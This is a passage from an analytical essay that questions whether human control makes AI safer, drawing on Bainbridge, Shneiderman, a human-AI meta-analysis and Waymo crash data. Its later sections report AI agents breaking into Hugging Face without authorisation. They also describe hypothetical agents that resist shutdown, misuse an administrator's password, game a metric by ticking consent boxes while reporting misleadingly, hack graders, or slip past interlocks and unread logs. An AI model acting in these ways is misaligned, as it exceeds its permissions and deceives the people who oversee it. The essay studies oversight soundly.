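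The Arendtian critique takes its idea of a human being from the political philosopher Hannah Arendt. She distinguished action, in which people who differ from one another speak, argue and begin something new together, from labour, which keeps people alive, and work, which produces lasting things. Definitions of human-centred AI mostly deal with workers with skills and users with needs, and hardly mention people who decide together how to live. *Making Sense of the Human in Human-Centered AI* makes a similar complaint, that prominent texts leave out political life.

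Suleyman's essay is open to this complaint. He starts by asking what kind of AI the world really wants and ends with the kind he believes it wants, which his team will build. He does invite public discussion of laws and limits, and Microsoft held focus groups before publishing the draft Code. A consultation lets people comment on how Microsoft's models should behave, but Microsoft decides whether to build them. A defender could reply that companies can't hold a vote on every product, and that elected governments should set the limits. Arendt's admirers might well agree, but then a company can't make AI human-centred on its own.

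### The case for a broad phrase

A defender of the phrase might answer all these critics by pointing to what it has achieved. Antena 3's *Un start-up de inteligență artificială, evaluat la miliarde de dolari*, a Romanian summary of the *New York Times* article, says "human-centred" has been a rallying cry for researchers and entrepreneurs since Stanford opened its institute in 2019. A broad phrase lets a philosopher, an engineer and an investor start working together before they have agreed on a definition, whereas they might never start if they first had to settle what "human" means.

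This is a good reply. humans& raised about $24 million per employee, with a staff of roughly 20. Research on how AI can help groups make decisions seems worth doing whatever its sponsors call it. At Stanford, funding for the same loose idea has supported an ethics review and research that embarrassed a tax authority.

Making this reply also means conceding a lot, because a phrase can bring together so many different people only if it excludes few. Harik said that many investors in humans& care where humanity is heading, which is a fairly easy condition to meet. The company's investors include Nvidia and Google Ventures. Nvidia sells chips for all kinds of AI, including the kind Peng left Anthropic to avoid, so it can support humans& without changing its plans. The work's usefulness and safety therefore have to be shown separately, by looking at the work itself.

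### What each promise says about safety

humans& makes only a partial safety claim. Peng's remarks suggest a harm, the replacement of workers, and a comparison with models trained to work autonomously. The systems it covers are the ones the company intends to build. What would count against it is less obvious, because software that joins up a team may reduce the need for the people who now do that. Scale Venture Partners calls the product "connective tissue", which is also a fair description of a project coordinator. If customers bought the software and then laid off their coordinators, the founders could say that everybody else was collaborating better than ever. To close off that reply, they would have to say in advance whose jobs they mean to protect.

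Microsoft's promise is more specific. It covers MAI models, which an observer can identify before anything goes wrong. The harms range from biological weapons to emotional dependence, but loss of human control is the one that gives "humanist" its meaning. The promise is weak because Suleyman contrasts his approach with an unlimited, highly autonomous superintelligence. Nobody has built one, so nobody can measure how much safer his approach would be. Comparing MAI models with competitors' existing agents would be far more useful.

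If an MAI agent resisted a shutdown, or used the administrator's password to finish its job, it would clearly have broken the Code, and that would count against the promise. Microsoft could say that the principle was right and the training had failed. One incident wouldn't refute that, but a high rate would if Microsoft published the rate from tests on real tasks and said beforehand what rate would lead it to withdraw a model.

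Other parts of the Code are much harder to check. Microsoft seems to know this, because it asks in the consultation where the language is "too loose to evaluate" and how to be more concrete about "human flourishing". An evaluator can watch whether a model stops moving files when told to. But to check whether an AI companion has helped a lonely person flourish, Microsoft would first have to define flourishing, and the evaluator would then have to follow that person for months.

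## Does more human control make AI safer?

Ben Shneiderman accepts that some systems, such as airbags, should have no human control. If his claim excludes such systems, it is that, for complex and poorly understood tasks, highly automated systems with a high level of human control are safer than equally automated systems that run without people.

Suppose two hospitals use the same software to choose drug doses. In one, a pharmacist can see each dose before the patient gets it, and can change or stop it. In the other, the software doses patients by itself. If more human control makes AI safer, the first hospital should have fewer overdoses, and its overdoses should rise if it later removes the pharmacist.

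Shneiderman reports no trial like this, so the evidence has to come from three similar situations. People have supervised automatic machinery for decades, thousands of volunteers have made decisions with an AI's advice, and some cars now run without a driver.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Designers often automate a process because they think its operators are unreliable. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers usually leave the same operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails. She argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

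Experiments on attention found that even highly motivated people can't effectively watch a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. Some plants tried to keep operators alert by making them write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Taking over from an automated system is hard because skills fade. An expert who has spent years watching may handle the controls like a beginner, and she will have to take over when something is wrong and she needs more skill than usual. She also won't know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn how the process was behaving. Someone who responds to an alarm has to act without that preparation.

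Bainbridge's most serious objection is that an operator who monitors a computer's decisions can face "an impossible task". If the computer decides faster than a person can, and takes more into account, the operator can't check the decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if managers brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for the job, it is unclear why they should trust the operator's judgement of the result.

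Her paper is a short argument based on earlier research, mostly about industrial plants, and doesn't measure how many accidents these problems cause. But Strauch, in a later review that borrows her title, *Ironies of Automation*, credits her with predicting concerns that have since led to accidents, and considers the ironies still unresolved.

Shneiderman cites Bainbridge among the critics of autonomy. He also mentions a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, after which American investigators warned against adding automation just "because we can". He thinks the name "Autopilot" encouraged drivers to pay less attention, and he blames the designers for letting drivers ignore warnings. But a Tesla driver could take the wheel or brake at any time, so on paper the car was highly automated and also gave the driver a great deal of control.

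A driver who has stopped watching the road doesn't seem to be really in control. This creates a problem for Shneiderman's two-dimensional framework, which treats automation and human control as independent. They may be independent when a company delivers a system, but after a year in which the machine has handled nearly everything, the operator is out of practice and barely paying attention, so she has less control even though the interface is the same. Shneiderman lists both fading skills and fading vigilance as difficult open questions.

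Bainbridge's remedies keep people involved. Operators could run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. An automatic system should fail obviously instead of hiding a fault by compensating for it. If a person has to follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by a method and at a speed the person can follow, even if that is less efficient. These measures cost money or reduce performance. The most reliable systems may require the most operator training, because their operators get so little practice.

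So her paper supports a supertool whose user makes real choices all day, such as a radiologist who opens and sorts the scans herself. It counts against a system that a person only watches, because the button for intervening will be least useful when it is needed.

### What people add to an AI's advice

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest collection of experiments on people working with AI. The researchers searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured how well people alone, AI alone, and people with AI did the same task. From 5,126 papers they kept 74, containing 106 experiments and 370 results. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

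To combine results on different scales, they used a measure called Hedges' g. Leaving out a small correction for sample size, it is:

g = (average score of people with AI − average score of the better one alone) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the scores vary. If it is 10 points on some test, a g of −0.23 means the combination scored 2.3 points lower than the better of the two would have alone.

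On average, people working with AI did better than people working without it (g = 0.64), but worse than the stronger of the two, person or AI, working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The effect depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI did better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). One study in the collection gave people the same kind of help with three tasks, two of which show the contrast. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong, whereas people who can barely spot a fake review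 can't tell when to overrule the AI.

The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so this is a reasonable test of one common kind of human control, the right to accept or reject what the AI recommends. That right clearly made the results worse for the hotel reviews and better for the birds. The bird result fits the narrower version of Shneiderman's claim, where the person has knowledge the machine lacks.

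A defender of supertools could say that accepting or rejecting an answer is a poor sort of control. Vaccaro and colleagues would partly agree. They think results might improve if the AI did only the parts of a task it is clearly better at, but only three of the experiments divided the work in advance like that. Those three showed a small average gain (g = 0.22) that could easily be chance. Tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, also showed an average gain (g = 0.19) that could be chance, while tasks where they chose between fixed options showed a loss (g = −0.27). Showing the AI's confidence and explaining its answer, which interface designers often recommend, made no significant difference on average.

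Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) offer a more hopeful reading in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*. In a version revised in May 2026, they re-examined all 74 studies and found that most gave people little chance to learn. The typical participant came for one session, got no practice, worked through about 30 cases and was never told which answers were right. Only 10 studies had any conditions in which people received this feedback.

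When people got explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When people got both, the combination tended to do better (g = 0.30, with an uncertainty range of −0.18 to 0.48). This fits Bainbridge's view that people learn to run a process only by using what they know and seeing the results. But none of the studies varied the feedback while keeping everything else the same, so the ones with feedback may have differed in other ways.

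In three studies detailed enough to track people over time, participants learned to go along with a better AI when they had informative signals. This improves the results, but it does so by having people overrule the AI less. Such signals are also hard to provide for the accidents that matter most. A volunteer can find out in a second that a hotel review was fake, but a doctor may not learn for weeks, if ever, that a scan she passed as clear showed a bleed.

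These studies also stop in mid-2023. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so more tasks today probably resemble the hotel reviews and fewer resemble the birds.

### A worse score can be safer

Almost all of these experiments measured performance, usually the share of answers that were correct, and a system can give fewer correct answers and still do less harm. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that in radiology or bail decisions it may be worth keeping people involved if they catch rare errors with extremely serious consequences.

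Suppose a company's AI agent makes payments and gets 98 in every 100 right. Each correct payment is worth £100 to the company, and each wrong one costs it £10,000. For every 100 payments, the company gains £9,800 and loses £20,000, so it ends up £10,200 worse off.

The company then has a clerk approve every payment. She wrongly blocks one good payment in ten but catches nine in ten of the bad ones. On average, the company now gains £8,820 and loses £2,000, for a net gain of £6,820. The agent and the clerk together make the right decision only 90% of the time, compared with 98% for the agent alone, so she would have looked like a failure in an experiment that counted correct answers.

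The result depends on how well she can spot bad payments. If they look exactly like the good ones and she catches none, she still blocks a tenth of the good payments and the company loses £11,180, more than it lost without her. So the meta-analysis rules out the idea that having a person approve things always helps, but it doesn't refute the claim that human control makes AI safer.

### Cars without a driver

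On his 2020 chart, Shneiderman placed the self-driving cars of the time at high automation with inadequate human control, and the safe car of 2040 at high levels of both. He called the idea of a car that drives safely while its passengers read or sleep "seductive", and suspected that it overstated what was possible within ten years. A year later, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, he wrote that to become safe enough, cars would need interfaces that allow "meaningful human control", even as automation increased.

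Passengers in several American cities can now read or sleep in a car with no driver. Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the country, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without one by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
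| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo counts the crashes it has to report to the federal road safety regulator, whoever was at fault. It takes its figures for human drivers from police records, leaves out freeways, and adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because the regulator estimates that 32% of them are never reported to the police. This adjustment is debatable, but without it Waymo's rate of injury crashes would still be about 74% lower than that of human drivers.

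Waymo has an obvious interest in these numbers and chose the methods, but it publishes a list of the crash reports it used so that others can repeat the work. In an outside check published in July 2026, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police.

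IIHS researchers had to read the reports one at a time to identify those crashes. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, only 22% of 736 reports involving automated vehicles qualified, since companies have to report scrapes that an ordinary driver would ignore. Over about 50 million driverless miles, the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than for human drivers, very close to Waymo's own figure. The rate for all reportable crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes.

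The study also has weaknesses. It is based on only 64 driverless crashes, according to Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the cars didn't use freeways during the study and often drive empty, which lowers the number of people a crash can injure. The human average also includes people who are drunk or half asleep, so a sober, attentive driver would compare better. The mileage came from Waymo, since other companies don't have to publish theirs. Still, two different methods lead to the conclusion that the cars injure people much less often than human drivers do on the streets where they operate.

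To test Shneiderman's claim, researchers would have to compare driverless Waymo cars with the same cars under a person's supervision, and neither of these comparisons quite does that. Besides the 64 driverless crashes, IIHS counted 25 in which a person was supervising a Waymo car, but without knowing how far those cars had driven, nobody can say whether 25 is a lot. Even with the mileage, the comparison might mislead, because a company is likely to put supervisors in the cars it is least sure about.

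A Waymo car has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or about one every 1.5 million miles. At an average of 20 miles an hour, that is one every 75,000 hours, or 37 years of full-time work. A person supervising the car might spend her whole career waiting for the one crash she is there to prevent, and then have a second or so to prevent it. A street is more interesting to watch than a dial, and she would see plenty of near misses, but Bainbridge's research gives little reason to expect her to be ready.

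She couldn't prevent some crashes. An Arizona news report, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, describes a death in September 2025. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road, where an oncoming driver hit the rider and drove away.

Waymo's record is therefore strong evidence that cars can be safer than they are now without a high level of human control while they are driving. It does not show whether a well-designed form of human control could make them safer still.

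Shneiderman wrote both texts before these figures existed, but the texts could be used to reply that people would still control the cars, though not from the driver's seat. He recommended adding automation to cars in small, tested steps, and expected this to reduce the need for drivers. The regional centres he imagined would also keep track of near misses.

Human control can be useful without anyone taking the steering wheel. In May 2026 Waymo stopped using freeways in Phoenix and other cities because it needed to improve how its cars handled construction sites, according to the same Arizona report. Shneiderman had listed construction zones in 2020 among the special cases that full autonomy would struggle with. Waymo's managers had days or weeks to consider the decision, could check how the cars were doing before they made it, and could reverse it later.

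But the reply changes the claim. No control centre can brake for a child who runs into the road, so the car still has to do that alone. Passengers choose where to go, as they would in a taxi. If a manager's power to take cars off the freeway counts as high human control, the self-driving cars that Shneiderman rated lower in 2020 also had it, because their makers could withdraw them. By that definition, almost any product that a company can recall would be under high human control.

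### Agents that choose their own steps

A car has a narrow job on roads that have rules, whereas an AI agent may have to choose among thousands of actions that nobody listed in advance. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone's authorisation.

Shneiderman could fairly cite this incident as support for his view. The agents were highly automated and under little human control, with no user approving their steps, and it went badly. But it is less clear what kind of control would have helped. His control panels for chatbots let people express what they want more precisely, and the problem here wasn't that someone had expressed the wrong wish.

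Alignment researchers raise a similar, general objection that a control panel can convey what the user wants, but a system that chooses its own steps also has to act on it.

Suppose a charity asks an agent to find more subscribers for its newsletter. The manager uses sliders to set a £500 budget and a friendly tone, and a chart shows her the results. The agent finds that the quickest method is to tick the consent box for everyone who has ever donated. The manager can stop the agent with one click, but she sees no reason to on the chart, where subscriptions are rising steadily.

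She could have prevented this with an "only people who have agreed" setting, if she had thought of it. That would have fixed a badly specified request, but not an agent that training has made very good at raising the number and less good at respecting the setting. Such an agent might tick the boxes anyway, and if its reports are misleading too, she won't find out until the complaints arrive. She can direct the agent and stop it, but those powers are much less useful when she can't foresee what it will do.

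Jakob Nielsen, a usability expert, thinks this worry is mistaken even for AI that is far more intelligent than people. In a June 2026 issue of the newsletter *UX Roundup*, he argues that lions and people want to eat, dominate and reproduce because evolution gave them those drives, whereas AI is designed, has no such drives and "will do what it is told" (Nielsen, 2026). He thinks people will go on deciding what AI should do, though he expects it to have better judgement than they do within a few years.

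Nielsen is right that there is no reason to expect an AI system to have an animal's drives, but an agent can do something its owner would hate without them. A chess program takes the opponent's queen because that helps it win, not because it wants to dominate anybody. Developers train agents by rewarding good results, and an agent can get those by breaking into a grading system or ticking everyone's consent box. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

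Nielsen's prediction about judgement also makes his position harder to defend. If the agent soon judges better than its owner, she will be in the same position as the people checking hotel reviews. She could still give the orders, but she would be poor at telling whether the agent had carried them out well.

The best reply on Shneiderman's behalf is that restricting the agent makes it matter less what the agent tries to do. The charity could let it write emails but give it no access to the subscriber list, so that people can join the list only by filling in a form themselves. This restriction is an interlock, like the one that keeps a hot oven shut. Shneiderman recommends software interlocks, which check that a program receives only permitted inputs and produces only acceptable results. He also wants detailed logs, so that people can find out afterwards what went wrong. If a job is too dangerous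 even with these precautions, the charity shouldn't give it to an agent. Bainbridge reached a similar conclusion about nuclear reactors and other plants that can fail within seconds. Such a plant needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and engineers shouldn't build the plant if they can't provide one and a failure would be unacceptable.

This reply is reasonable but incomplete, and accepting it does the newsletter almost no harm. If the sign-up form breaks on a Saturday night, the agent can't repair it, so a few people have to wait until Monday.

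The drawback of these controls is much greater when an agent needs dangerous access to be useful. A company under attack from hackers might want an agent that can change its live servers at night. If the agent works only on a copy and an engineer has to approve each change, it can't do much damage, but the attackers may finish before she reads the first request. Even with a better interface, the company still has to choose between a safe agent that may act too late and a fast one that could bring down the company's network.

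Interlocks and logs are also weaker safeguards against a capable agent than against an appliance. Unlike an oven, an agent that is good at finding weaknesses in software may find one in the software meant to restrain it, so the interlock has to be much better than the ones Shneiderman describes. A complete log can still go unread. If an agent takes 2,000 steps overnight and a person spends ten seconds on each, the review takes more than five and a half hours, and any harm has been done by then.

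The company could have a second AI system read the log and raise an alarm. That would probably help, because the system wouldn't get bored. But Bainbridge asked in 1983 who notices when the alarm itself isn't working, and adding another machine leaves that question unanswered.

### Where human control helps

The first limit on human control is how quickly people must respond. Bainbridge thought people could take over from a machine by hand if the process could be left for several minutes while they worked out what was happening. With less time, they may still manage a response they have rehearsed many times. If a failure takes only a few seconds, the response has to be automatic, and people have to exercise control beforehand, for example by deciding where a car may drive or what an agent may access.

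When a decision can be undone, it matters less that people are too slow to approve it first. A spam filter works far too fast for anyone to approve its decisions, but that hardly matters if the user can recover a message from the junk folder later. An injection, a large payment to a stranger and an email to the wrong client are hard or impossible to undo. If there is time to wait, the best point for human approval is just before such a step. Otherwise, the designer has to rely on testing and interlocks, or not build the system.

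A person's ability to check the result probably matters most, because people can't reverse a mistake they haven't noticed. The clerk who approves payments saved the company a lot of money, even though she was worse than the agent at the job overall, because she could recognise most of the expensive errors. But a person with no medical training who asks an AI system to interpret a blood test doesn't make the answer any safer by approving or rejecting it.

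For tasks that pass these tests, there is good reasoning and moderate experimental evidence that human control makes automation safer. Drafting a contract with a lawyer in charge passes, because she has time, can recognise a bad clause and can change it before anyone signs. Braking for a pedestrian fails because it happens too fast for a person to step in. Much of the work companies now want to give agents is slow enough, but it fails because the person in charge can't tell from the result what the agent did to get it.

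This also means that Shneiderman picks out the wrong tasks when he recommends high human control for those that are complex and poorly understood. The recommendation should depend on who understands the task poorly. Pain relief is hard for engineers to automate because the patient knows something their sensors can't measure, so she should have some control. If the patient, the doctor and the engineers all understand a task badly, giving one of them control mostly determines who gets blamed when something goes wrong.
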